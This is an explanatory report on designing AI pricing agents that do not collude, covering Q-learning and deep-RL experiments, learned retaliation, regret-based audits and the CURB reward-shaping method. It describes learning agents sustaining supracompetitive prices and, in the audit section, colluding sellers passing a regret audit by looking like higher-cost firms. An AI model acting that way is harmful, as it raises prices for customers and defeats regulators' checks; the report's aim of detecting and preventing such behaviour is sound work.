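# Designing AI pricing and trading agents that do not collude: constrained objectives and transparent communication

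## How pricing agents come to hold prices up, and how this is measured

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set and update the prices a firm charges. Hotels and airlines have used it for decades, and it is now widespread among online retailers. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 algorithms helped price about a third of the 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon. Older programs follow rules written by people, while newer ones learn by trial and error which rules earn more profit. When several competitors use programs that learn, prices can settle above the level that competition would produce. This is usually called algorithmic collusion, although economists disagree about how much the word "collusion" should imply.

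A designer who wants to prevent collusion can change what a pricing agent is rewarded for or control what competing agents tell one another. Either way, the designer needs to know what prices competition would have produced and how learning agents come to depart from them.

### Why a firm might leave a profitable price cut alone

Most experiments use a model called Bertrand competition, in which all firms set prices at the same time and customers then choose where to buy. The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, where no firm can earn more by changing only its own price. If the products are identical and the firms have equal costs, the competitive price equals cost, because the cheapest seller takes the whole market. If the products differ somewhat, the competitive price is above cost, because a firm keeps some customers even when a rival is cheaper. The monopoly price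 is the higher price that would maximise the firms' joint profit. A supracompetitive price is any price above the competitive one, whatever the cause.

In Cournot competition, firms choose quantities rather than prices, and the market price falls as total output rises. Rivals bear part of the loss when one firm's extra output lowers the price, so each firm produces more than would maximize their combined profit. Firms collude in this setting by restricting output.

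If firms compete only once, a firm charging the monopoly price should always undercut its rival. If they compete repeatedly, the rival can respond to a price cut today by lowering its own price tomorrow, so a firm that cares enough about future profit may keep its price high. A response that makes the original cut unprofitable in this way is called retaliation, or punishment. The folk theorem in game theory generalizes this to show that, when players are sufficiently patient, a wide range of outcomes better for them than the competitive one can be equilibria of the repeated game, so a high price may be a rational choice for every firm.

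### A market with two firms

The market that most of this literature borrows has two firms with one product each. A customer buys from firm 1, from firm 2 or from nobody, and the share of customers who choose firm $i$ is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}$$

This form is called logit demand. The 2 is the quality of each product. The 1 in the denominator stands for buying nothing, which has value 0. The 0.25 measures how differentiated the products are, and the smaller it is, the more readily customers switch over a small price difference. Each unit costs 1 to make, so a firm earns $(p_i-1)\,q_i$ per potential customer.

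A firm acting alone maximizes its profit by setting its price so that $p_i - 1 = 0.25/(1-q_i)$. When both firms do this, the price is about 1.473. A single owner of both products would instead set $p - 1 = 0.25/(1-q_1-q_2)$, which gives a price of about 1.925. The two conditions differ only because the joint owner keeps customers who switch from one product to the other.

| Both firms charge | Share buying from each | Profit per firm | Price-based index | Profit-based index |
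|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (competitive) | 0.471 | 0.223 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.700 | 0.435 | 0.304 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.365 | 0.337 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns hold the standard measures of how far a market has moved from competition towards monopoly:

$$\text{profit-based index} = \frac{\bar\pi-\pi_N}{\pi_M-\pi_N}, \qquad \text{price-based index} = \frac{\bar p-p_N}{p_M-p_N}$$

where $N$ marks the competitive benchmark, $M$ the monopoly benchmark and the bar an average over the firms. At a price of 1.70, halfway between the benchmarks, the price-based index is 0.50 and the profit-based index is 0.71. Profit climbs steeply just above the competitive price and flattens out near the monopoly price, so the first half of the price rise brings most of the extra profit. A paper that reports 0.7 on one index and a paper that reports 0.7 on the other have therefore found quite different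 prices.

If one firm keeps its price at 1.925, the other maximizes its profit for a single round by cutting its price to about 1.66. This raises its profit from 0.337 to 0.412 and leaves the rival with 0.201. Suppose both firms then return to the competitive price permanently. The firm that cut its price gains about 0.074 once and loses about 0.115 in every later round. The discount factor $\delta$ is the weight a firm puts on next round's profit relative to this round's. The cut is unprofitable once $\delta$ exceeds $0.074/(0.074+0.115)$, or about 0.39. Real firms that reprice daily or hourly have a $\delta$ far above that, so discounting would not prevent high prices in this market. The open question was whether software without this reasoning built in would also arrive at high prices.

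### Q-learning and the experiment of 2020

The software in question was mostly Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. For a pricing agent, the situation $s$ is usually the pair of prices from the last round and the action $a$ is the agent's next price. The estimates sit in a table, one cell for each combination. After every round the agent observes its profit $\pi$ and the new situation $s'$, and revises the one cell it has just used:

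$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much weight new experience gets relative to old. The agent usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes picks one at random to explore, and does so less often as the run goes on. The table contains no model of demand or of the rival. But because the situation includes the rival's last price, the finished table is in effect a rule for reacting to that price, and such a rule can include retaliation.

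Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two such agents into the market above and ran each experiment 1,000 times. The agents chose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive level to slightly above the monopoly level. They had a one-round memory, no information about demand and no way to send messages. Each run ended when neither agent's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds, which took about 850,000 rounds at mid-range settings.

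Across a wide range of learning and exploration settings, the profit-based index was between 0.7 and 0.9. In the paper's main setting, it averaged 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three, and 0.56 with four. If both firms in the two-firm case charge the same price, 0.85 corresponds to a price of about 1.77, or roughly 0.65 on the price-based index. Most of the 15 available prices lie above the competitive one, so two agents picking among them at random would already score about 0.5 (calculated directly from the demand formula). The level of the index alone therefore does not establish that the agents have learned anything.

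Calvano and colleagues also tested what sustained the high prices. When they made the agents short-sighted, with $\delta$ at 0.35, the index fell to 0.16, barely above the 0.12 that would result from rounding the competitive price up to the next available one. Agents without memory scored little higher. In a second test, after learning was complete, they forced one agent to cut its price for a single round. Where both agents had settled at 1.78, the other agent dropped its price to about 1.54 in the next round, a fall of some 13%. The first agent, now choosing its own price again, priced just above that. Both then returned to their earlier prices, in most cases within five to seven rounds. The episode cost the first agent 3 to 4% of its discounted profit, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Calvano and colleagues take this price war as evidence of learned punishment. *Algorithmic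 Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) confirms the high prices but disputes that interpretation.

The study presents these results as a proof of concept, and two of its limits matter for designing a remedy. First, the coordination is specific to the agents that trained together. When trained agents were matched with new partners, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2 before recovering. Second, learning is very slow. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, points out that at one price change an hour, a million rounds would take dozens of years.

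### How much depends on the algorithm

Whether pricing agents collude depends a good deal on the learning algorithm, but no one can yet predict the outcome just from knowing which algorithm they use. Q-learning, for example, is sensitive to its settings. Bichler and colleagues summarise two findings: Abada and co-authors found that agents that keep exploring enough do not collude at all, and Asker and co-authors found that the outcome depends on how the agent updates its table. An agent can update only the value of the price it charged, or it can also work out what the other prices would have earned and update their values too. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), whether the algorithm learns from these counterfactual profits determines whether prices end up competitive.

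Simpler algorithms mostly arrive at competitive prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2024) studies bandit algorithms, which keep a running score for each price and ignore rivals' prices. It proves that an important class of these ends up at or next to the competitive price in standard Bertrand markets, and in its simulations most of the others do too. The main exception is UCB (upper confidence bound), which always chooses the price with the highest plausible profit. Identical copies of UCB tend to try the same prices at the same time, and their prices can drift upwards together. When UCB was paired with a different algorithm, prices fell quickly to the competitive level, and the effect was much smaller with more than three sellers.

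The evidence on deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network replaces the table, is mixed. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common argument that if simple algorithms can learn to collude, more complex ones will be a greater risk. Some results fit this argument. In *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) gave deep Q-learning agents a memory of ten rounds and found that they reached a collusive outcome faster than tabular agents. In the same two-firm market, Frick's agents using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that adjusts the pricing rule directly, scored above 0.8 on the profit-based index within about 5,000 rounds. These PPO agents charged high prices whatever the rival did and did not retaliate. A rival could easily exploit such an agent by undercutting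 it, so a firm would have little reason to keep it running.

Frick's main experiment used another deep method, soft actor-critic, for 50,000 rounds, or about six years of hourly prices. The mean index was only about 0.3, with runs ranging from 0.1 to 0.6. A one-round price cut brought no gain in 36% of the tests, and in most of the others it typically gained only some hundredths of a percent. So agents can learn to retaliate faster, but on this evidence they don't do so reliably, and it isn't especially profitable.

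*Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) comes closest to isolating the cause. With the same small table and training budget, the Q-learning update reached collusive prices and a policy-gradient update did not. High prices can also arise without a table of reactions or any threat. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), sellers fit a mistaken model of demand and charge the price that is best under that model, and their prices can settle above the competitive level. Pairs of language-model agents, which use a large language model to read instructions and market history and make decisions, can also sustain high prices, though in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) the arrangement broke down when the partner was a Q-learner.

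Much of the evidence links high prices to similarity between the agents. Grondin and colleagues varied how quickly one of two Q-learners stopped exploring and found that the slower learner could exploit the one that had already settled, which made it hard to reach an arrangement profitable for both. The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol markets with two local stations, where Bichler and colleagues report that margins rose by 28% after both adopted pricing software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* adds that margins did not rise when only one station adopted it. But as Grondin and colleagues object, such field studies cannot distinguish a collusive strategy from a better pricing model introduced at the same time.

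### Messages, silence and shared software

Competition law has long been concerned with both high prices and how firms arrive at them. Explicit collusion is coordination reached by exchanging messages. In one clear case, a United Kingdom investigation found that online poster sellers had formed a cartel and used simple pricing software to carry it out on Amazon. Tacit collusion is coordination reached only by observing and reacting to rivals' market behaviour, and it is legal in most jurisdictions. Calvano's agents had no channel between them, so they could only have colluded tacitly. The paper notes that they "leave no trace whatever of concerted action".

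Shared software fits neither description well. Several rivals may send their data to one vendor, whose model then recommends a price to each of them. Their prices move together through the common model, so the sellers don't have to communicate or react to one another. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) distinguishes its independently learning sellers from those in work by Cao and Hu, where a shared AI model produces the high prices. The legal position also differs. Grondin and colleagues cite a brief in which the US Federal Trade Commission says that existing law already covers rivals that use the same pretrained algorithm or agree on its settings.

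The first family of remedies, called reward shaping, adds a term to the agent's reward that penalises coordination. It acts on market behaviour, which is all a designer can act on when collusion is tacit, and it could in principle also weaken an agreement that agents had reached by talking. Which behaviour it discourages depends on what the added term measures. A penalty on retaliation would miss Frick's PPO agents and the sellers with the mistaken demand model, because neither retaliates. A penalty on high prices would catch them, but it needs an estimate of the competitive price, which is known exactly (1.473) only in the simulation.

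The second family restricts, records or publishes the messages agents send one another. This targets explicit collusion but does nothing about agents that never communicate. A rule could also withhold rivals' prices, which retaliation depends on. Even that would not be a complete answer, since the UCB agents ignore rivals' prices and their own prices still drift upwards in matched pairs. When sellers share pricing software, the channel to control is the one between each seller and the vendor. A penalty would have to go into the vendor's objective, because the sellers' own agents, if they have any, do not choose the price.

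## Deciding what the agent should be penalised for

To penalise collusion, a designer has to turn it into a number that a program can compute from the data it has. Researchers do not agree on a definition, although *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) observes that many definitions include sustained high prices. There are four main candidate tests. An outcome test measures how far the price is above the competitive price. A conduct test measures how the agent reacts when a rival cuts its price. A regret test measures how much more the agent would have earned by consistently choosing differently, and a process test checks for messages that propose or accept coordination. The four tests need different data, and each wrongly flags some firms that are only competing.

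### Prices, reactions and messages

The price-based index is an outcome test whose benchmark depends on estimates of demand and costs, so any error in those estimates affects the penalty. Suppose customers in the standard two-firm market switch a little less readily than the designer thinks, with a differentiation parameter of 0.30 rather than 0.25. The competitive price is then about 1.546 instead of 1.473, and two firms that are competing as hard as they can will score 0.16 on the index. Ordinary swings in demand cause the same problem. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, give the example of hotels in a business district, which can all charge more during the week because they all know that demand is higher then.

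An outcome test can also miss harm. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) study auctions in which each bidder's own bids look exactly like competitive ones and only the link between bidders has changed. If two bidders each draw a bid at random between 0 and 1, the higher bid averages 2/3 when the draws are independent and 1/2 when they always coincide, so the seller loses a quarter of its revenue. Testing each bidder's record separately cannot detect this. In an experiment with twenty language models, they found a weak link of this kind between two deployments of the same model. The unexplained parts of their bids had a correlation of 0.053, compared with 0.0001 for different models.

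A conduct test compares the prices an agent would charge after a rival's price cut with those it would charge if the rival had not cut its price. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026), for example, bases its penalty on the total variation distance between price distributions. The designer can give the agent hypothetical price cuts and record the prices it sets, while an outside auditor has to wait for real cuts.

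A test that penalises every reaction to a rival's price cut would also penalise ordinary competition. In the standard market, if a rival cuts its price from 1.78 to about 1.60, a firm maximising only this round's profit would charge about 1.53 (calculated from the demand formula). Calvano's agents charged 1.54, a reaction interpreted as punishment in the original study. In the replication in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, the responding agent's price fell further, to about 1.47 on average, so some learned reactions go beyond an ordinary best response. To penalise only the excess, the designer has to know the ordinary best response, which again requires an estimate of demand.

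In the replication, when the experimenters forced one agent to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, the other agent dropped its own price from about 1.78 to about 1.51, in 960 of 1,024 pairs. A test therefore has to compare the reaction to a price cut with what happens when the price doesn't change, because comparing it with the reaction to a rise would show little difference. A reaction also doesn't show that the threat of punishment deters price cuts. A one-round cut lost money in 92% of pairs, but the best available deviation against the same partner raised profit by 17.5% on average. Frick's results are more favourable to the punishment reading, since the drop and recovery appeared in every run that reached equilibrium play. However, the same pattern also appeared in about 20% of the runs in which a price cut was profitable, where it was too weak to deter the cut. If reactions are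 sometimes only a by-product of whatever keeps prices high, penalising them could remove the reactions without lowering prices.

The process test is closest to how competition authorities already work. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes the traditional approach as banning backroom deals and trusting that fair prices will follow. The test needs a complete record of what agents sent one another and a way to classify it. It is ordinary for an agent to tell its customers that costs have gone up and that prices will rise on Monday, but a rival could read the same sentence as an invitation to raise its own prices. The designer also has to decide what counts as a message. In its suit against RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords, the US Department of Justice alleges that landlords shared sensitive information through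 the software.

### Regret and swap regret

Regret compares what a seller earned with what it would have earned at other prices if the rival's prices had stayed the same. Suppose ten customers buy from the cheaper of two sellers, or split evenly if the prices are equal, and each unit costs the seller 2. The rival charges 6 in half the rounds and 4 in the other half.

| Seller's price | Profit when the rival charges 6 | Profit when the rival charges 4 | Average |
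|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| 6 | 20 | 0 | 10 |

If the seller always matches its rival, charging 6 against 6 and 4 against 4, it earns 20 and 10, or 15 on average. The best fixed prices in the table also earn 15 on average, so the seller's external regret, the gap to the best fixed price, is zero.

Yet every time the seller charged 6, it could have charged 5 and earned 30 instead of 20. Swap regret measures how much more the seller would have earned by replacing each price it used with the best alternative. Replacing 6 with 5 gains 10 in half the rounds and replacing 4 gains nothing, so the swap regret is 5 per round. The rival is in the same position. Both sellers have zero external regret while their price averages 5, although a single round of competition on this price list would give 3 or 4.

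In general, take a seller with unit cost $c$ that charges $p_t$ in round $t$ and would sell $x_t(p)$ at price $p$. Its swap regret over $T$ rounds is

$$R=\max_{\sigma}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[(\sigma(p_t)-c)\,x_t(\sigma(p_t))-(p_t-c)\,x_t(p_t)\Big]$$

where $\sigma$ is any rule that replaces each price with another. External regret is the same quantity when $\sigma$ has to send every price to one and the same replacement. A no-regret algorithm is one whose external regret goes to zero as rounds accumulate, whatever the rival does, and a no-swap-regret algorithm is one whose swap regret does. If all sellers have vanishing swap regret, play approaches a correlated equilibrium of the single-round game. In this equilibrium every price is a best response given what the price itself reveals about the seller's information. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) reaches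 a similar conclusion by another route, proving that no-swap-regret algorithms always meet its condition for avoiding collusion and that external-regret algorithms may not.

Penalising regret appeals to designers because nobody has to know the competitive price. In the standard two-firm market, each firm has a regret of 0.074 per round when both charge 1.925. Regret falls to 0.017 when both charge 1.70, and to zero when both charge 1.473. A regret penalty would therefore apply to Frick's PPO agents, which charged high prices without retaliating. It would also penalise an innocent seller that is simply bad at pricing. Hartline and his co-authors accept this, arguing that good algorithms are readily available and a profit-seeking firm has no business reason to use a bad one.

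### Auditing regret from a seller's own log

To compute regret, an auditor needs to know how much the seller would have sold at prices it did not charge. Hartline and colleagues solve this by having the algorithm randomise its prices. In every round the seller logs the probability it gave to each price, the price it drew and the quantity it sold, but nothing about its rivals. If it drew 1.60, which had probability 0.1, and sold 0.4 units, the auditor enters sales of 0.4/0.1 = 4 units at 1.60 for that round and zero at every other price. A single entry can be far from the true demand, but over many rounds the entries average out to it.

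From these estimates the auditor computes the swap regret. The seller's cost is unknown, so the auditor repeats the calculation for every cost in a plausible range and keeps the lowest result. After adding a margin for statistical error, the auditor passes the seller if the total is at most $2r$, where $r$ is the target level of regret. Given enough rounds, a seller whose true regret is at most $r$ passes with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and a seller whose regret is at least $2r$ at every plausible cost fails with at least that probability. Enough rounds means

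$$T \ \ge\ 2\ln\!\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\left(\frac{k\bar p}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\underline\pi}+1\right)^2$$

where $k$ is the number of price levels, $\bar p$ the highest price and $\underline\pi$ the smallest probability the algorithm gives to any price. With ten price levels up to 1, a target of 0.01, a minimum probability of 1% and 95% confidence, this comes to about 170 billion rounds. It is a worst-case bound, but it explains why the proposal suits online markets with very frequent sales.

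The minimum probability obliges a seller to charge prices it believes are bad. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drop this requirement. For a price the seller never considered, their audit assumes the demand least favourable to the seller: as many sales as at the next lower price it did use, or the whole market if it used no lower price. They call the regret calculated this way pessimistic regret, and their guarantee applies to it instead of the true regret. More algorithms can pass this audit, but some honest ones still fail. A shop that always charges one list price would normally fail however hard it competed, because the audit assumes it could have charged more without losing a customer.

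Their simulation shows the opposite error. Two simple Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 played a million rounds and mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the 0.50 and 0.55 of their best equilibrium. At the first seller's true cost, the estimated regret was about 0.012. When the auditor also considered a cost of 0.3 plausible, the estimate fell to about 0.003, under the example threshold of 0.006, and the seller passed. It passed without lying about its cost, because its prices looked like those of an honest seller with a higher one. This loophole matters much more to an outside regulator than to the firm's own designer, who knows the true cost and can use it to compute regret.

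### High prices with no threat behind them

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) presents the case that most complicates the choice between conduct and regret. Two sellers with no costs choose prices between 0 and 1, and customers will pay up to 1. The cheaper seller takes the whole market, so the competitive price is close to 0. One seller, the learner, uses any no-regret algorithm. The other draws its price from the same fixed distribution in every round, regardless of what the learner does.

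Suppose this second seller draws its price evenly between 0 and 1. The learner learns that its best price is 0.5, which wins half of the rounds and earns 0.25 per round. The random seller wins the other half at an average price of 0.25, and so earns 0.125 per round. Customers pay 0.375 on average, whereas competition would push the price close to zero. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove more generally that if the second seller does at least as well as it would by drawing evenly at random, both sellers earn a fixed share of the monopoly profit, however fine the price grid.

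Under a better distribution, the second seller's price exceeds any level $p$ between $1/e$ and 1 with probability $1/(ep)$. The learner then earns $p \times 1/(ep) = 1/e$ at every price in that range, so it gains nothing by undercutting, and a tiny adjustment to the distribution keeps its price near the top of the range. The second seller undercuts it with most of its draws and also earns about $1/e$. Customers pay $2/e$, or about 0.74 of the monopoly price. This is the continuous version of what Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found numerically for grids of up to 200 prices. If the learner has no swap regret, the pair of algorithms is also an approximate Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither seller would gain appreciably by switching to any other algorithm.

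A conduct test works poorly here because the second seller never reacts to anything and so scores zero. A crude conduct test would instead penalise the learner, which lowers its prices if its rival becomes cheaper, as part of learning to compete.

Measuring regret for both sellers identifies the right one to penalise. The learner passes. The second seller earns about 0.37 per round against a learner charging about 0.98, when a steady price of 0.97 would have earned 0.97 against those same prices, so its regret is around 0.6. It accepts that regret because the learner would not stay at 0.98 if undercut every time. Regret deliberately leaves out the rival's later response. Hartline and his co-authors reject policy regret, which counts that response, because sellers that minimise it can settle on high prices.

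Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, objects to calling this outcome "collusion", since only one of the two sellers departs from competitive behaviour. He still concludes that regulation has to cover such sellers and sellers who naively fail to optimise, because the two may be hard to tell apart. For the design of a penalty, the label matters less than which sellers the penalty applies to. A seller can achieve low swap regret alone, which Hartline's survey *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) counts as an advantage of using it to define competitive behaviour. But a firm that builds it into its own agent has no guarantee of competitive prices if its rival does not do the same.

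Requiring the rival to meet only the weaker guarantee, low external regret, does not rule out prices above cost either. *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (2026) constructs an equilibrium with such prices in which one seller has low swap regret and the other has low external regret. Hartline, Wang and Zhang likewise show that one seller can steer a common type of learner into high prices for a constant fraction of the rounds while both sellers have vanishing external regret.

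Some other high prices that arise without threats may be less of a worry in practice. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that when algorithms without memory reach such prices, the outcome is very sensitive to timing and becomes unlikely if firms update at different times. That should apply to cases like the matched UCB pairs, which depend on trying the same prices at the same time. It is less reassuring about a seller with a fixed price distribution, which does not rely on timing.

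### A cost rise that hits both firms

If the cost of a unit rises from 1 to 1.2 for both firms in the standard two-firm market, the competitive price rises from 1.473 to about 1.650. Both firms charge the new price without colluding.

An outcome test that still uses the old benchmarks gives the two agents a price-based index of 0.39 and flags both. A conduct test flags neither, because neither has cut its price. It may flag them later if the cost falls back to 1 and one firm cuts its price a round before the other, because the second cut will look like retaliation unless the test holds cost fixed. A process test has nothing to flag unless the agents discuss the increase.

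Regret depends on what the auditor knows about costs. If the log contains the cost in each round, both firms have zero regret before and after the rise. The Hartline audits, however, assume one fixed cost within a known range. Suppose half of the audited rounds come before the rise, the range runs from 1 to 1.2, and the auditor knows demand exactly. The single cost that gives the lowest regret is then about 1.10, at which the old price looks slightly too low and the new one slightly too high. The regret at that cost is about 0.0027 per round, and more data will not reduce it.

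Two colluding firms, by comparison, had a constant cost of 1 and held their price at 1.70 throughout. The auditor can assume that their cost was 1.2, which lowers their regret to about 0.0009. They therefore look better than the honest firms, which a stricter threshold would fail first. Auditing the two periods separately clears the honest firms but still lets the colluding firms claim a cost of 1.2. Logged costs deal with both problems, as the colluding firms' regret is then 0.017. Hartline, Wang and Zhang suggest that regulators could require third-party pricing software to log the costs its users enter.

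The table shows how the four tests apply to this cost rise, to unknown demand, and to the learner facing a fixed price distribution. The regret row refers to swap regret.

| Test | Common cost rise | Unknown demand | High prices without threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Flags both firms until someone updates the benchmark | Puts the error in the benchmark straight into the penalty | Flags the high prices, but not which seller causes them |
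| Conduct | Passes the rise; may flag a later fall if firms reprice at different times | Detects a reaction, but cannot separate punishment from an ordinary best response | Misses the seller with the fixed distribution; may flag the learner |
| Regret | Passes both firms if the log includes costs; otherwise leaves a small regret that more data will not remove | Estimates demand from the seller's own price changes, which can take a very large number of rounds | Flags the seller with the fixed distribution and passes the learner |
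| Process | Passes both firms unless their messages discuss it | Works as before | Misses it, because nobody sends a message |

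## Penalising retaliation in a learning agent's reward

A conduct test can be used during training as well as to detect retaliation afterwards. An agent that loses reward for failing the test while it is still learning may never learn to retaliate. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, by Karthik Sivachandran and Rohan Paleja of Purdue University, proposes a method of this kind called CURB (Collusion Unwinding via Reward shaping and Belief injection). In the textbook account of tacit collusion, the threat of a price war keeps prices high, so CURB penalises agents for fighting price wars. It also gives each agent invented experiences in which its own price cut goes unanswered.

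### From a price history to a penalty

CURB records the last 500 rounds and flags any rival price below the median rival price in that record as a cut (in a Cournot market, it flags any quantity above the median quantity). It then splits the agent's own prices into those that followed a cut and those that did not. The penalty depends on how far apart the probability distributions of the two groups are.

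The measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in probability, ignoring their signs:

$$d(\mu,\nu)=\tfrac12\sum_{p}\,|\mu(p)-\nu(p)|$$

It is 0 if the agent prices the same way after both kinds of round and 1 if the two groups have no price in common. Suppose an agent uses three prices.

| Agent's price | Probability after a rival's cut | Probability otherwise | Difference |
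|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 1.70 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1.90 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The distance is half of 1.2, or 0.6. The agent learns from a reduced reward,

$$\tilde r = r-\lambda\, d$$

where $r$ is its profit in the round and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Sivachandran and Paleja scale profits so that each firm's monopoly profit is 1. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, this agent therefore loses 12% of monopoly profit in every round until its behaviour changes and the old rounds drop out of the window. If there are several rivals, it pays for the one it reacts to most. A filter cancels the penalty unless the agent's average price is lower after cuts than after other rounds, so an agent that answers cuts by raising its price pays nothing.

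Total variation distance ignores how far apart the prices are. The distance is 1 whether an agent always responds to a cut by dropping from 1.90 to 1.70 or by dropping from 1.90 to 1.50. CURB therefore can't distinguish a price war from the modest reduction that a firm maximising this round's profit would make. Firms that always charge the competitive price incur no penalty, because they don't react to cuts.

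The penalty is more likely to fall wrongly on firms whose prices move together for innocent reasons. Two competing hotels might both charge a low price on the same two consecutive nights each week and a high price on the other five. Each hotel then charges the low price 50% of the time after a low-priced night at its rival and 20% of the time after a high-priced one. The distance between these probabilities is 0.3, although neither hotel is reacting to the other. CURB's tests hold demand and costs fixed in the markets where it runs, so they don't expose this problem.

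The 500-round window causes problems both early and late in training. Early on, agents pick prices almost at random. With 15 prices and the window split evenly between the two groups, an agent that ignores its rival will still show an average distance of about 0.13 from sampling error alone. Late in training, there may be nothing to measure. If exploration fades exponentially at the rate listed for these experiments, the window contains on average less than one random price per agent after about 1.55 million rounds. If the rival's price never moves, CURB has no cuts to flag, and an agent can keep a threat in its table without being penalised.

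### Inventing price cuts that go unpunished

Even if the penalty works and neither agent reacts to the other, both might still charge the monopoly price all the time. One of them should eventually learn by trial and error that undercutting is more profitable, but this may not happen if both have already settled on that price. The injected experiences are meant for this case.

Every 100 rounds, CURB adds five invented rounds to each agent's training data. In each one, the agent cuts its price while its rivals keep theirs unchanged, and the demand formula determines the agent's profit. For instance, if both firms charge 1.925, a cut to 1.66 earns a scaled profit of 1.22, compared with 1.00 for keeping the price at 1.925. A Q-learner updates its table with this result immediately, while a deep Q-network stores it in its replay buffer, the set of past rounds it trains on.

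This is close to the counterfactual updating that Asker and co-authors studied. Frick notes that such updating typically brings prices down to the competitive level. CURB uses only one invented round for every twenty real ones.

### The theorem and its threshold

The formal guarantee concerns simple penal codes, a concept from the economist Dilip Abreu. A simple penal code gives the firms a path of prices to follow and one punishment path for each firm, which begins when that firm deviates. It must be a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning no firm can gain by departing from the plan at any point, even during a punishment. A code is trivial if the punishment paths are the same as the original path, so deviating leads to no punishment.

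Sivachandran and Paleja's theorem is about two firms with a finite set of prices and bounded profits. It assumes that:

- the firms follow a deterministic path until someone deviates, and their learned pricing rules no longer change;
- the situation each agent observes contains everything in the history that matters for profit;
- CURB measures the distance from the exact probabilities in the pricing rule, and not from a sample of 500 rounds;
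- at most a share $\alpha$ of flagged prices are not real deviations, and at most a share $\alpha$ of unflagged prices are.

If $\alpha$ is below $\varepsilon^*/2$ and the penalty strength is above a threshold $\lambda^*$, the theorem says that any simple penal code at which the penalised learning comes to rest is trivial. The threshold is

$$\lambda^*=\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\varepsilon^*-2\alpha},\qquad \varepsilon^*=\frac{(1-\delta)\,\Delta^*}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}$$

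Here $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest profits a firm can make in one round, $\delta$ is the discount factor, and $\Delta^*$ is the discounted profit a firm loses by being punished. Multiplying $\Delta^*$ by $1-\delta$ turns it into an average loss per round. To impose a loss of that size on its rival, an agent must change its own behaviour by at least $\varepsilon^*$, measured in total variation distance. Milder punishments can involve smaller changes in behaviour, so they need a larger $\lambda$.

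The threshold is easy to estimate for the standard two-firm market. On the usual price grid, from 1.43 to 1.97, a firm's scaled profit runs from about 0.27 (charging 1.97 against a rival at 1.43) to about 1.27 (charging 1.66 against a rival at 1.97). The difference is almost exactly 1, so $\varepsilon^*$ is roughly the average loss per round and $\lambda^*$ is roughly one divided by that loss. The table gives three cases, calculated for this report from the demand formula with a discount factor of 0.95. The thresholds assume that the flag never errs. The middle row uses the average loss that *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* measured after a one-round price cut in 1,024 pairs of trained Q-learners.

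| How the rival punishes a cut | $\varepsilon^*$ | Threshold $\lambda^*$ | Flag errors must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to the competitive price permanently | 0.34 | 2.9 | 17% |
| Reacts as trained Q-learners did on average | 0.031 | 32 | 1.5% |
| Does just enough to cancel the gain from the best one-round cut at the monopoly price | 0.011 | 90 | 0.6% |

The penalties that worked in the experiments were between 0.2 and 0.5. The published algorithm requires $\lambda>\lambda^*$, but $\lambda$ was well below $\lambda^*$ in every run. Because $\varepsilon^*$ can't exceed 1, even the most severe punishment would leave the threshold at about 1 or higher. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the successful runs, though they are evidence of how CURB performs in practice.

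The proof also has a weak step. It takes a retaliating agent's pricing rule and constructs a second rule that behaves after a price cut exactly as the first does without one. The second rule incurs no penalty and at worst gives up the whole profit range in every round, so with a large enough $\lambda$ it gets a higher reward than the first. The conclusion is that learning can't have converged to the first rule.

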